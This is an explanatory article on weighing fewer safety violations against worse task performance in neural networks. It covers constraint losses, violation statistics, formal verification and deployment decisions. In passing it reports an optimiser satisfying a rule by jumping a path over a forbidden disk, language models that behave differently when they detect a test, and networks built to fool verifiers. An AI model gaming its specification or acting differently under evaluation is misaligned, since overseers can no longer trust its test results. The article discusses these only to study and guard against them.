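# Weighing fewer safety violations against worse performance when deploying neural networks

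## What does the engineer have to decide?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Instead of setting these by hand, engineers choose a score that is high when the network does its job badly, run the network on examples, and use an algorithm called gradient descent to change the parameters in small steps that lower the score. This works well for skills that are easier to show than to describe, such as steering a car or moving a robot arm. It works less well for rules. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020) pointed out in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications* that one sentence is enough to tell a person to move slowly near fragile objects, but a network may need a very large number of demonstrations to learn the rule.

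Engineers can instead build the rule into the training. The resulting network usually breaks the rule less, but often does its original job somewhat worse. Someone then has to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable for the intended use. The decision starts from measurements of both changes and depends heavily on how engineers make those measurements.

### The two losses

The *main loss* is the number that training minimises to make the network good at its primary task. For a forecasting network, it is the prediction error. For a robot that copies a person's movement, it is the distance between the robot's movement and the person's. A *specification* is a precise statement of what the network's outputs must or must not do for given inputs. A *violation* is an output that breaks the specification.

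A specification can have many clauses. The one in *GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) is for a simulated medical robot that fetches medicine for a disabled patient. Throughout the 50-second task, the robot must stay below a speed limit and out of the areas around the desk, chair and bed. It must also spend five seconds at the medicine cabinet, then five at the bedside, and then return to its dock.

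Such a specification either holds or fails, but gradient descent needs a measure of whether a small change in the parameters makes matters better or worse. Engineers therefore translate the specification into a *constraint loss*, a score of how badly the output breaks it. The score is differentiable, which means that it has a slope for the algorithm to follow. In the version that Innes and Ramamoorthy used for robot movements, each part of the specification is translated separately. For "x must be at most y", the score is x − y when that is positive and zero otherwise. If a path must stay at least 0.1 away from some point, a position 0.06 away scores 0.04. "Always" takes the highest score over all time steps, "eventually" takes the lowest, and "and" takes the higher score of two clauses. Because maximums and minimums have corners where the slope is undefined, training uses slightly smoothed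 versions.

Training then minimises a sum:

combined loss = main loss + penalty weight × constraint loss

The engineer picks the *penalty weight*, a fixed number, before training starts. At zero, the network trains on the main loss alone. At 4, one unit of constraint loss counts as much as four units of main loss. This weighted sum of the two losses is still common. For example, *Modal Logic Neural Networks* (2025) uses a weight to trade task accuracy against logical coherence.

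### A path around a disk

In *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) trained a network to reproduce a curve traced across a plane by a simulated demonstrator. The curve is a sequence of 100 points with small random wobbles. The network reproduces it by setting the parameters of a dynamic movement primitive, a set of equations that behaves like a damped spring drawn towards a goal and so gives smooth paths. The main loss is the *imitation loss*, the average squared distance between corresponding points on the network's path and the demonstrator's. The researchers trained the network on imitation loss alone, then repeated the training with a constraint loss added at a penalty weight of 1.

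They wrote the rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually, or until something else happens. They proved in the proof assistant Isabelle that, as the smoothing approaches zero, their constraint loss goes to zero exactly when the rule holds. The proof guards against a problem reported in an earlier version of the work, *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving* (Chevallier and Whyte, 2022), which found that Innes and Ramamoorthy's code did not always match the definitions in their paper.

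| Rule | What the path must do | Imitation loss | Change | Constraint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Follow the demonstration | 0.0587 | – | – |
| Avoid | Always stay outside a disk of radius 0.1 around (0.4, 0.4) | 0.0681 | +16.0% | 0.0263 |
| Patrol | At some time reach (0.2, 0.4), and at some time reach (0.85, 0.6) | 0.0694 | +18.2% | 0.0448 |
| Until | Stay at or below height 0.4 until the horizontal position is at least 0.6 | 0.0688 | +17.2% | 0.0193 |
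| Compound | Stay outside a disk of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0.5), at some time touch (0.7, 0.5), and never rise above height 0.8 | 0.0807 | +37.5% | 0.0284 |
| Loop | Reach (0.4, 0.8) and later (0.2, 0.6), which makes the path cross itself | 0.0800 | +36.3% | 0.0486 |

Every rule made the network's imitation worse, and the two that forced the largest detours had the largest effect. The imitation loss and the loss for breaking the rule cannot both reach zero, because an imitation loss of zero would require the network to follow the demonstrator's path exactly, and that path breaks the rule.

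Because of the smoothing, the constraint losses would stay above zero even for a path that fully satisfied the constraints. A smoothed maximum of 100 zeros is slightly positive, so at the researchers' setting a path that never came near the disk would still score about 0.005 × ln 100, or 0.023. Smoothing therefore accounts for most of the 0.0263 in the Avoid row. The Patrol rule takes minimums over time instead of maximums, and smoothing can add no more than about 0.007 to its score, so most of the 0.0448 in that row must be actual distance between the path and the points it was supposed to reach.

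Chevallier and colleagues accordingly warn against comparing losses across rules, which may measure different things: depth inside a disk, height above a line, distance from a target. The 2022 experiments show how misleading the comparison can be. Under the Until rule the network had a constraint loss of 0.0207 and crossed the line slightly too early, which is a violation. Under the Avoid rule it had a higher loss, 0.0239, and kept clear of the disk. (A simpler optimiser in the 2025 work, with no speed limit, satisfied the disk rule by jumping over the disk between two time steps.)

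The percentages also need care, because they depend on the starting loss and on whether distances are squared. In Chevallier and Whyte's experiments, avoiding the disk raised the imitation loss from 0.0047 to 0.0146. That increase of 0.0099 is almost the same as the 0.0094 in the table, but it tripled the loss instead of raising it by 16%, because the starting value was so much lower. A 37.5% rise in average squared distance is a rise of about 17% in typical distance.

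### What a larger weight does

Chevallier and Whyte also trained with the compound rule at two penalty weights. With a weight of 1, the path briefly entered the forbidden disk and did not quite reach its target. With a weight of 4, it avoided the disk and came closer to the target. The higher weight raised the imitation loss by 12.6%, from 0.0318 to 0.0358, and lowered the constraint loss by 7.6%, from 0.0291 to 0.0269. By the smoothing arithmetic above, even a path that satisfied the rule would have a constraint loss of roughly 0.0265, so the higher weight removed most of the avoidable loss.

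An engineer can use the combined loss to choose between the two networks only after deciding how much a unit of constraint loss matters, because the ranking depends on that weight. With a weight of 1, the network trained with a weight of 1 scores 0.0609 and the network trained with a weight of 4 scores 0.0627, where lower is better. With a weight of 4, they score 0.1482 and 0.1434 respectively. The ranking reverses at a weight of about 1.8. The engineer therefore needs a reason other than the combined loss for choosing the weight.

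Neither loss measures harm or benefit. A path that clips the edge of the disk might injure someone, or it might do no harm because whoever drew the disk left a generous margin. Innes and Ramamoorthy's tests on a real robot show the same problem with the imitation loss. The robot had to pour rubber ducks from a cup into a container without spilling any. The researchers had demonstrated the movement by remote control and noticed that they often tipped the cup too early, so they added a rule against tipping it until it was close to the container. The constraint loss fell from 0.0833 to 0.0038, and the imitation loss rose almost ninefold, from 0.0033 to 0.0293. The imitation loss measured similarity to a flawed demonstration, so at least part of the increase came from correcting the flaw. An engineer who read only that loss would conclude that the robot had become much worse at its task.

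The engineer may also want to check whether reducing violations worsens performance at all. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) reports that adding a weighted constraint loss left average task performance almost unchanged and improved it on sudoku puzzles, where the constraints are tightest. Path-following is nearly the opposite case, because its rule directly contradicts the training data.

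### Three decisions and who makes them

Deploying a system trained with these losses requires three decisions: what penalty weight to use, which model to choose, and whether to approve the system for use.

Whoever runs the training usually chooses the weight. Chevallier and colleagues kept their default of 1. In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) trained image classifiers to respect rules about which categories resemble each other (a car is more like a truck than a dog). For each combination of rule, data and logic, they tried 15 weights between 0 and 10 and kept the one with the highest combined prediction and constraint accuracy. They describe this search as too resource-intensive for real applications. A search like this also optimises a formula that doesn't account for how much harm a misclassified image or a broken rule would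 do.

The development team normally chooses which of the trained networks to deploy. Flinkow and colleagues' results on a set of clothing photographs illustrate the choice. A classifier trained without the safety rule labelled 77.55% of images correctly and satisfied the rule on 84.31%. Training with one translation of the rule into a loss gave 64.64% accuracy and 97.28% compliance, and another translation gave 76.88% and 95.94%. Most people would choose the last network, because the second gives up about twelve points of accuracy for a little over one point of compliance. But if each remaining violation could kill someone and a wrong label would only annoy them, the second network might be the better choice. These percentages don't measure how much harm each kind of error would do, so the team has to judge that from its knowledge of how the network will be used.

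Approval covers the whole product, including the network, its sensors, its fallback measures, the people who supervise it and the place where it will operate. In its AI Risk Management Framework, which is currently being revised, the US standards agency NIST says the decision to deploy should be based on the relative risks, impacts, costs and benefits in context, with input from a broad set of interested parties. The companion guidance, *Manage*, treats whether to deploy as a separate decision and notes that an AI system may not be the right solution. A model with some remaining violations can pass at this stage if other safeguards catch them, although even a good model can fail if the rest of the product is weak.

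In a small laboratory, one person may make all three decisions, and a weight chosen for convenience could then become the safety policy without anyone noticing. Larger developers split the work. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe the procedure at Waymo, the driverless-taxi company where they work. Each testing method has an owner, who reports on the release under review and recommends performance targets. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board approves the targets and the release.

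The board judges residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures have been applied. Besides approving or refusing a release, it can limit the total mileage, divide that mileage between cities, roll the release out in stages, or exclude conditions such as dense fog until confidence improves. It considers both safety violations and performance. The twelve criteria Favarò and colleagues list include compliance with traffic rules and "impeded progress", which covers improper stops, slowing and stranded vehicles. Each criterion has its own targets, and none formally outranks the others. The board combines them by qualitative judgement because the company does not think a single numerical total of the risks is currently achievable.

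Outside authorities may also have to agree. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approves the conditions under which driverless cars may operate. Waymo attached the department's approval letter of 21 November 2025 to a filing with the state's utilities regulator.

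## What does a lower violation count show?

Suppose adding a constraint loss cuts a network's safety violations from 12 to 4 in 10,000 test cases. Some of the drop could be chance, and even a real drop may not make the system much safer if the remaining violations are the dangerous ones.

### Four measures of violation

The *violation rate* is the share of tested cases in which the network breaks the specification. The *size* of a breach is how far the output goes past the limit, such as how deep a path goes into a forbidden area. *Harm* is the damage the breach causes. A *formal proof* establishes, without counting violations, that for every input in a stated region the output meets the specification or misses it by no more than a stated amount.

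These measures can rank the same two networks differently. In a made-up example, two networks steer a small robot past a vase with a radius of 6 cm. The specification forbids the robot to enter a disk of radius 10 cm around the vase's centre, so the robot touches the vase only if it goes at least 4 cm into the disk.

| Measure | Network A | Network B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations in 10,000 runs | 12 | 4 | B |
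| Average depth of the violations | 0.9 cm (eleven of 0.5 cm, one of 5 cm) | 3 cm (all four) | A |
| Vases broken | 1 | 0 | B |
| Greatest depth that a proof leaves possible, from any starting point | 6 cm | 10 cm | A |

The owner of the vase cares about the third row, but that row is based on a single accident. Engineers often use violation depth as a substitute because accidents are too rare to give a useful count. Average depth is a poor substitute here because harm starts abruptly at 4 cm, and the average doesn't show the one run that went further. Network B broke nothing, but each of its four violations came within 1 cm of the vase.

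Researchers often combine the frequency and size of violations into one total. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of simulated robot tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and reward. Some tasks add a fixed amount to the violation total at every time step in which the robot breaks a speed limit, and others add an amount that grows as the robot rises above a permitted height. The researchers call a network safe if its average violation total per run stays below 25. If each speeding step adds 1, a network could therefore count as safe even if its robot sped for 24 steps in every run.

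Another common total is expected harm, which multiplies the probability of each kind of breach by the damage it does and adds the results. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, warns that a small expected value never makes an irreversible harm acceptable. A team can leave that question open by reporting the four measures separately.

### How much a small count can prove

The simplest case is a test with no violations at all. If the true violation rate is p, a single case passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would still happen 5% of the time:

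(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 10,000 clean cases, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000. *R-BED* reports that, under the exact formula, a team needs 29 clean trials to bound the rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

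Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derived the same bound for small drug trials. One of their examples is a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, doctors can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. Carter and Woolson warn that this result doesn't show the treatment makes the drug harmless.

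The bound is an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. Regulators use the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this can make a side effect look more common than it is. A smaller trial gives a higher bound even when the drug's true rate of side effects is the same.

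A test with no violations is especially weak evidence that an already low violation rate has fallen further. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how strongly such a result on 520 harmful prompts, the size of a widely used test for language models, favours one harm rate over another. It favours a rate of 1 in 200 over 1 in 100 by a factor of about 14, but 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000 by a factor of only 1.3. About 4,600 prompts without a violation would be needed to reach a factor of ten in the second comparison, according to Kaur's formula.

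For rare, independent events, the standard error of a count is about its square root, and that of the difference between two counts is about the square root of their sum. If the team tested its old and new networks on separate sets of 10,000 cases and found 12 violations with the old network and 4 with the new one, the difference is 8 and its standard error is √(12 + 4) = 4. The usual 95% interval is 8 ± 1.96 × 4, or between 0.2 and 15.8 fewer violations per 10,000 cases.

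Even that interval is slightly too favourable, because the bell curve behind it fits such small counts badly. An exact calculation starts from the fact that if both networks had the same violation rate, each of the 16 violations would be equally likely to come from either one. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would then happen 7.7% of the time. The exact 95% interval puts the new network's violation rate between 8% and 110% of the old one's. The new network probably has a lower violation rate, but the test doesn't rule out a slightly higher one. With 120 and 40 violations in 100,000 cases each, the bell-curve interval would narrow to between 5.5 and 10.5 fewer violations per 10,000 cases.

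A team can calculate in advance how many test cases it needs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives an interval formula for small failure rates. If the true rate is half the permitted limit, the number of cases needed to bring the 95% interval below the limit is about 7.7 divided by the limit. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, that is 77,000 cases, compared with 30,000 if the team expects no violations.

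### The same cases and other training runs

The team can learn much more from the same 10,000 cases by running both networks on all of them. Cases that both networks pass or both fail don't help show which is better, so the comparison depends only on the cases where one passes and the other fails.

If the new network's 4 violations are all among the old network's 12, the new network fixed eight violations and introduced none. Eight differences in the same direction would happen by chance 0.8% of the time, and the simple interval becomes 2.5 to 13.5 fewer violations per 10,000. If the two sets of violations don't overlap, the totals are still 12 and 4, but the new network fixed twelve violations and introduced four, and the exact test gives 7.7% again. A paired test also gives the engineer a list of the new violations, which may reveal a new kind of failure.

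These intervals apply to one pair of trained networks. Training starts from random parameters and usually presents the examples in random order, so a second run produces a different network with a different violation rate. When Tomilin and colleagues repeated training with new random starts, their confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five runs and slowly after that, and the team chose ten runs. Anyone deploying one fixed network mainly needs test results for that network. If they plan to retrain it every month, they also need to know how much the results vary between runs.

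A team that trains a network several times may be tempted to report only the best run. Suppose ten networks all have a true rate of 12 violations per 10,000 cases, and the team tests each on its own 10,000 cases. There is more than a one-in-three chance that the best network will show 6 violations or fewer, which would look as if the rate had halved. Testing that network again on new cases removes this bias.

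### How the count can fall while the danger remains

A specification covers only the hazards written into it. The rules for the simulated medicine-fetching robot described earlier cover its speed, the furniture and the order of its stops, but not a visitor who steps into its path. Training could reduce violations of those rules to zero and leave the risk to visitors unchanged. It could also increase that risk if the robot learns to avoid the furniture by moving through the part of the room where people walk.

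*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) presents a method for bounding the chance that the next task will produce a kind of failure not yet seen. The developer can recalculate the bound after every task and stop testing once it is low enough. The bound holds at all times simultaneously, whereas an ordinary 95% bound would lose its guarantee under such repeated checking, because the developer would have many chances to stop when it was too low by chance. The method still needs someone who can recognise a new failure on seeing it, so it helps with failures that nobody foresaw when writing the specification, but not with harm that leaves no trace in the test record.

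The count can also mislead when the test cases differ from the cases in use. Suppose 9,900 of the 10,000 cases are in daylight, 100 are at night, and all 4 violations happen at night. The violation rate in the test is 0.04% overall but 4% at night. A vehicle that drives at night half the time would have a rate of 2%, fifty times the overall test rate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* notes that existing test cases often don't follow the distribution that a system meets in operation.

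Engineers can correct for a known difference by giving more weight to the underrepresented cases. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026) weight each case by how much more probable it is in use than in the original data, for example when a hospital with older patients adopts a method calibrated at another hospital. But weighting adds no new cases, so it can't make up for a lack of data. The night-time rate above is based on only 100 cases, and its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 10%. Weighting also can't correct for a difference that nobody recorded.

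Most troublingly, a lower count may mean that training found a gap in the rule, as in the earlier example of a path that jumped over a forbidden disk of radius 0.1. Chevallier and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust the path's 50 points directly, without a network, and the rule checked only those points. None lay inside the disk, so the constraint loss was zero, even though a robot following the path would have driven straight through it.

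The researchers then limited the distance per step to 0.15 and limited the acceleration, and the optimiser produced a wide arc around the disk. The speed limit alone reduces how far the path can cut into the disk between checked points, but doesn't keep it out entirely. Two points 0.15 apart can both lie just outside the disk while the straight line between them passes 0.034 inside. Checking the points against a larger disk, of radius 0.125, would prevent this for straight-line motion.

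Another of their experiments shows that a gap between a written rule and the intended behavior can matter for one system and not for another. The path had to make two loops, and the researchers wrote a simplified rule that required it to visit each loop's two points in the right order but allowed it to mix the loops together. When they adjusted the path directly, it satisfied that rule without making the two loops. A stricter rule produced both loops but made each training step more than 70 times slower. When a neural network generated smooth paths from spring-like equations, the simplified rule consistently produced both loops. An engineer who reused the simplified rule with a different kind of path generator could therefore get a path that satisfies the rule without making both loops.

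A language model may similarly learn to refuse the exact prompts in a test but still answer the same requests when they are reworded, and some models can behave differently when they detect a test. Kaur therefore requires good test results to generalise beyond the test's prompts, as well as a large enough sample and realistic inputs.

### Proof compared with testing

A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove a statement about every input in a region. A successful proof removes the statistical uncertainty for that region because it covers every input, but it does not correct any omissions in the specification.

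Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, reported how hard it was at the time to formally verify a network. Their network had to find the centre of a toy road in pictures from a small robotic car. They collected 385 pictures and reduced them to greyscale images of 112 × 112 pixels, so that a network of about 234,000 parameters would be enough. The specification required that a slight change to an image move the predicted centre only slightly. They trained one network on the images alone and another with an added constraint loss, calculated on the worst image changes that a search could find.

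Training with the constraint loss greatly increased the share of predictions that met the specification, and improved predictions on the altered images. It did not guarantee that predictions would meet the specification, so the researchers tried verifiers. A leading tool could not handle a network that outputs coordinates unless they modified it. Of four other tools, two did not support the network's layers, one stopped with an error and one returned "unknown".

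Another tool did return bounds. For pixel changes of 0.001 on a normalised scale, it bounded the horizontal position of the centre between 9 and 107 for the network trained without constraints, and between 8 and 107 for the network trained with them, in an image 112 pixels wide. At changes of 0.01, the bounds covered the whole image for both networks. Verifiers of this type calculate a range that contains every possible output but may be much wider than necessary, so these bounds neither contradict nor prove the improvement seen in the tests. Even tight bounds would have applied only to small changes to images the team already had, not to images of a new stretch of road.

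Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021) had more success by making the calculated bound part of the training in *Failing with Grace*. Their simulated robot was a rectangle that moved and turned through two rooms and a corridor. They divided all its possible positions and orientations into cells and, for each cell, calculated a box that must contain the robot's next position and orientation. Training penalised the part of each box that lay outside the known safe region. They raised the penalty weight over 50 rounds and split cells into smaller ones where they needed more precision.

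| Controller | Fall in bounded unsafe volume | Main loss before | Main loss after | Rise in main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers, fine cells | 84.6% | 3.4200 | 3.6659 | 7.2% |
| Three hidden layers, coarse cells | 54.4% | 3.4200 | 3.6114 | 5.6% |
| Two hidden layers, fine cells | 30.9% | 3.5345 | 3.7948 | 7.4% |

The unsafe volume is an upper bound on the volume of starting states that could take the robot out of the safe region in one step. Unlike a test count, it covers the whole space and doesn't depend on which paths the researchers sampled. None of the three volumes reached zero, so Vlantis and colleagues did not prove that the robot was safe. A small unsafe region in the doorway, where the robot passes on every trip, could also cause more collisions than a large one in a corner, so the volume can't be read as a probability. Some of the difference between the first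 two rows may come from cell size, because larger cells give looser bounds.

Proofs also apply to a mathematical model of the network, and the deployed program differs from it slightly because computers round numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the precision and order of a computer's arithmetic operations and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. An ordinary network is unlikely to fail this way because it isn't designed to deceive, but a team with a proof still has reason to test the finished system on the hardware it will run on.

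### Choosing a network under a violation limit

A team with several candidate networks can combine the choice and the statistical test. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, designed a procedure for choosing among settings of an already trained network, and the same reasoning covers a fixed list of separately trained networks:

1. Choose a constraint level, the highest acceptable violation rate, and an acceptable probability of error, such as 5%.
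2. Run every candidate on a set of calibration cases that played no part in its training.
3. For each candidate, calculate the chance that a network exactly at the limit would show so few violations.
4. Keep the candidates for which this chance is no greater than the error probability divided by the number of candidates.
5. Deploy the kept candidate that performs best on the main task.

With at least 95% probability, every candidate that the team keeps meets the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 and the team has 10,000 calibration cases, so that a network exactly at the limit would average 10 violations. A single candidate passes with 4 violations or fewer. With ten candidates, the stricter threshold in step 4 allows each at most 2, so a network with 4 violations would fail.

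The team can avoid this penalty by fixing the order of the tests in advance, for example from the highest penalty weight to the lowest. It then tests each candidate at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives a method for finding a good order from the data. The method uses one part of the calibration cases to find the Pareto front. A candidate is on the front if no other candidate is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. The method then tests only the candidates on the front, using the other part of the calibration cases.

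These guarantees assume that the calibration cases are independent and come from the same distribution as the cases encountered in deployment. The limit must be set separately, usually from an analysis of the system's hazards. Sometimes no candidate passes, and the procedure returns nothing.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a simpler method for systems with one adjustable level of caution. An example is a run-time filter, a separate component that checks the network's output and blocks it when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold. For yes-or-no violations, the team picks the least cautious setting, such that this setting and all more cautious ones satisfy:

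(violations + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

With 10,000 cases and a limit of 1 in 1,000, this rule allows 9 violations, while *Learn then Test* allows a single candidate only 4. The rule is more lenient because its guarantee is weaker. The violation rate meets the limit on average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn, rather than with 95% confidence for the set it actually drew.

In a medical example, the researchers used 1,000 calibration images to adjust a network that marks polyps in images of the gut, so that it would miss at most 10% of the polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.87%, which is within the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits still had a miss rate above 10%, though part of the spread between splits comes from the limited number of images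 used for checking.

Conformal risk control assumes less about the data, only that the order of the cases carries no information. But it also requires that more caution never makes any individual case worse. Without that condition, the actual rate can exceed the limit by almost any amount. A filter that only blocks outputs may meet the condition if blocking is harmless. Retraining with a higher penalty weight usually doesn't, because the new network can fail on cases that the old one handled.

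Researchers have recently loosened this requirement. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces it with a condition on how stable the selection is when the calibration data change slightly. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adjusts how far a new controller may depart from one already known to be safe. For a short list of retrained networks, *Learn then Test* already works without the requirement, but it needs more calibration cases or a stricter count.

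## What does a higher main loss cost in use?

The main loss is an average over many cases, so small errors everywhere and large errors in a few dangerous cases can raise it by the same amount. The rise alone therefore isn't enough to predict what the extra error will do once the system is in use.

Suppose a network estimates the distance to nearby cars, and retraining raises its average error from 20 cm to 21 cm. If every estimate is 1 cm worse, the car will brake as well as before. But the average also rises by 1 cm if 999 estimates in 1,000 stay the same and the remaining one is 10 m worse, and that could cause a crash. Squaring the errors before averaging would give the large error more weight, but it wouldn't distinguish a misjudged car directly ahead from one parked two lanes away.

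Varshney (2016) points out in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* that most losses compare only the prediction with the correct answer, while the harm an error does to people also depends on the situation. Rare situations add little to the average loss, and the network has few examples of them to learn from. The average also matters less when a system will handle only a few cases. Varshney argues that for a diagnostic network used on a handful of patients, the largest error matters more than the average one.

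### Prediction error and driving

Many driving networks learn by imitating people, with a main loss such as the distance from a human driver's path. Researchers can measure this error on recorded drives, or they can let the network drive in a simulator, where each mistake changes what it sees next. A small steering error can then take the car to a position that never occurred in the training data, where the network makes a larger error.

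*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven driving systems. The system with the smallest path error had the second-worst driving score in simulation. The rank correlation between path error and driving score was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with better driving. With only seven systems, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.9 to 0.5, so we can't rule out a strong relationship.

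*Sequence of Expert* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made a closer comparison by training the same architecture on the same data with different random starts. The networks had almost identical losses but drove very differently, and the best driving often came from versions saved early in training. Similarly, in *Lao Siji* (2026), longer training on recorded drives gave the lowest path error among related networks but also added the most failures where the car was at fault.

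In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Waymo researchers kept the architecture and loss function the same and changed only the scale of training. As the loss fell, so did the number of failures in simulation. The researchers suggest that other studies found no such link because those studies compared networks with different architectures, sizes and training objectives. But adding a constraint loss also changes the training objective, so the Waymo result doesn't show that engineers can rely on the main loss when deciding whether to add one.

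### Late braking, false alarms and excessive caution

Worse task performance can be dangerous even if the network never breaks its specification. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated cars following another vehicle on a highway. When a car's perception lost the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds, the controller treated it as a new object when it reappeared and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. At 108 km/h, a car travels 18 m in that time. Collisions occurred in 27.3% of these runs.

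False detections can also be hazardous. A car that brakes for an object that isn't there may be hit from behind, and people who receive many false alarms may stop responding to real ones. A network that misses fewer objects because it reports more detections, both true and false, could therefore make the system less safe.

Too much caution may also worsen performance. Of eight systems for which Wang and colleagues had full results, SafeDrive scored best at avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but it came only fifth in simulated driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but their data support that explanation only weakly. The scoring rules they used for this comparison exclude slow driving from the main score, and two systems that outranked SafeDrive in simulation had made less progress than it did on recorded drives.

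### From a hazard to a tolerable miss rate

Engineers can sometimes calculate how much worse a network can perform before the system is no longer safe enough. Pai (2025) did this for an aircraft emergency braking system in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. While the aircraft taxis, a network searches camera images for "No Entry" signs that mark restricted areas, and the system alerts the pilots when the network finds one. The system can also brake, but Pai analyses only the alert.

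1. **Set a safety objective for the hazard.** The hazard is that the pilots get no alert as they approach a restricted area. They should be looking for the signs anyway, so the safety assessment classes a missing alert as minor, and aviation guidance accepts a minor failure once in 1,000 flight hours.
2. **Divide the objective among the causes.** A fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the component faults behind it, allocates 4 in 10,000 per flight to missed signs. Pai assumes four-hour flights with an average of two signs each and halves the figure to 2 in 10,000. This is the limit for the learned component, which consists of the network and the software that processes its inputs and outputs.
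3. **Count the images available.** At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 m during the pilot's three-second reaction time and 20 m while braking. The system must detect signs from up to 85 m away, which leaves about 19 m, or 1.2 seconds. The design provides 12 images for the decision.
4. **Choose a confirmation rule.** The system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more.
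5. **Calculate the tolerable miss rate for one image.** If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the chance of missing it altogether is the sum, for i from 7 to 12, of

C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images the network gets wrong. For p = 0.1, the probability of exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 0.0000468. Eight or more misses add 0.0000034, for a total of about 0.5 in 10,000.

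| Chance of missing the sign in one image | Chance of missing it altogether, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| 12.4% | 2.0 |
| 15% | 6.7 |

The limit is therefore about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which leaves a margin for measurement error. To measure the miss rate to within half that margin with 99.9% probability, the team would need 26,393 independent test images.

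The answer depends on the confirmation rule. If five detections were enough, the network could miss the sign in about 17% of images, but false alerts would become more common. Suppose the network also reports a sign in 10% of images that contain none, with these errors again independent across images. A set of twelve such images would trigger a false alert about 5 times in 10,000 under the six-detection rule and about 43 times in 10,000 under the five-detection rule. Pai leaves false detections to future work and acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic because they ignore them.

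An earlier analysis of the same system used a different statistical approximation and allowed a 19% miss rate with five detections. By Pai's formula, the system would miss about 4 signs in 10,000 at that rate, which is twice the limit.

### When the misses come together

The calculation assumes that missing a sign in one image doesn't change the chance of missing it in the next. But 12 images taken in about a second show almost the same scene, and a fixed network always gives the same output for the same input. If the network misses a faded sign once, it will probably miss it again a tenth of a second later.

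Pai acknowledges that the images aren't independent. The paper defends assuming independence on the grounds that the assumption is used only to set the requirements, and that the team must verify the finished system on realistic, correlated images. This is reasonable if the team tests the system over whole approaches to signs. A team that measures only the miss rate for single images could meet the 10% requirement and still be far from the safety objective.

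A short calculation shows how far. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) models correlated perception errors with a hidden event that makes several of them likely at once. Suppose that in 1% of approaches, low sun makes the network miss the sign in all 12 images. To keep the overall miss rate at 10%, the network must miss 9.1% of images in the other approaches, where the formula gives a 0.000027 chance of missing the sign altogether. The combined chance is

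0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.000027 = 0.01003

or about 100 in 10,000, which is 50 times the limit.

| How the 10% of missed images occur | Signs missed altogether, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.5 |
| All 12 images in 0.1% of approaches, the rest independently | 10.5 |
| All 12 images in 1% of approaches, the rest independently | 100 |
| Only as complete failures, in 10% of approaches | 1,000 |

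A test on single images would give the same result in every row. To stay within the limit, the network must miss every image in fewer than about 1.5 of every 10,000 approaches.

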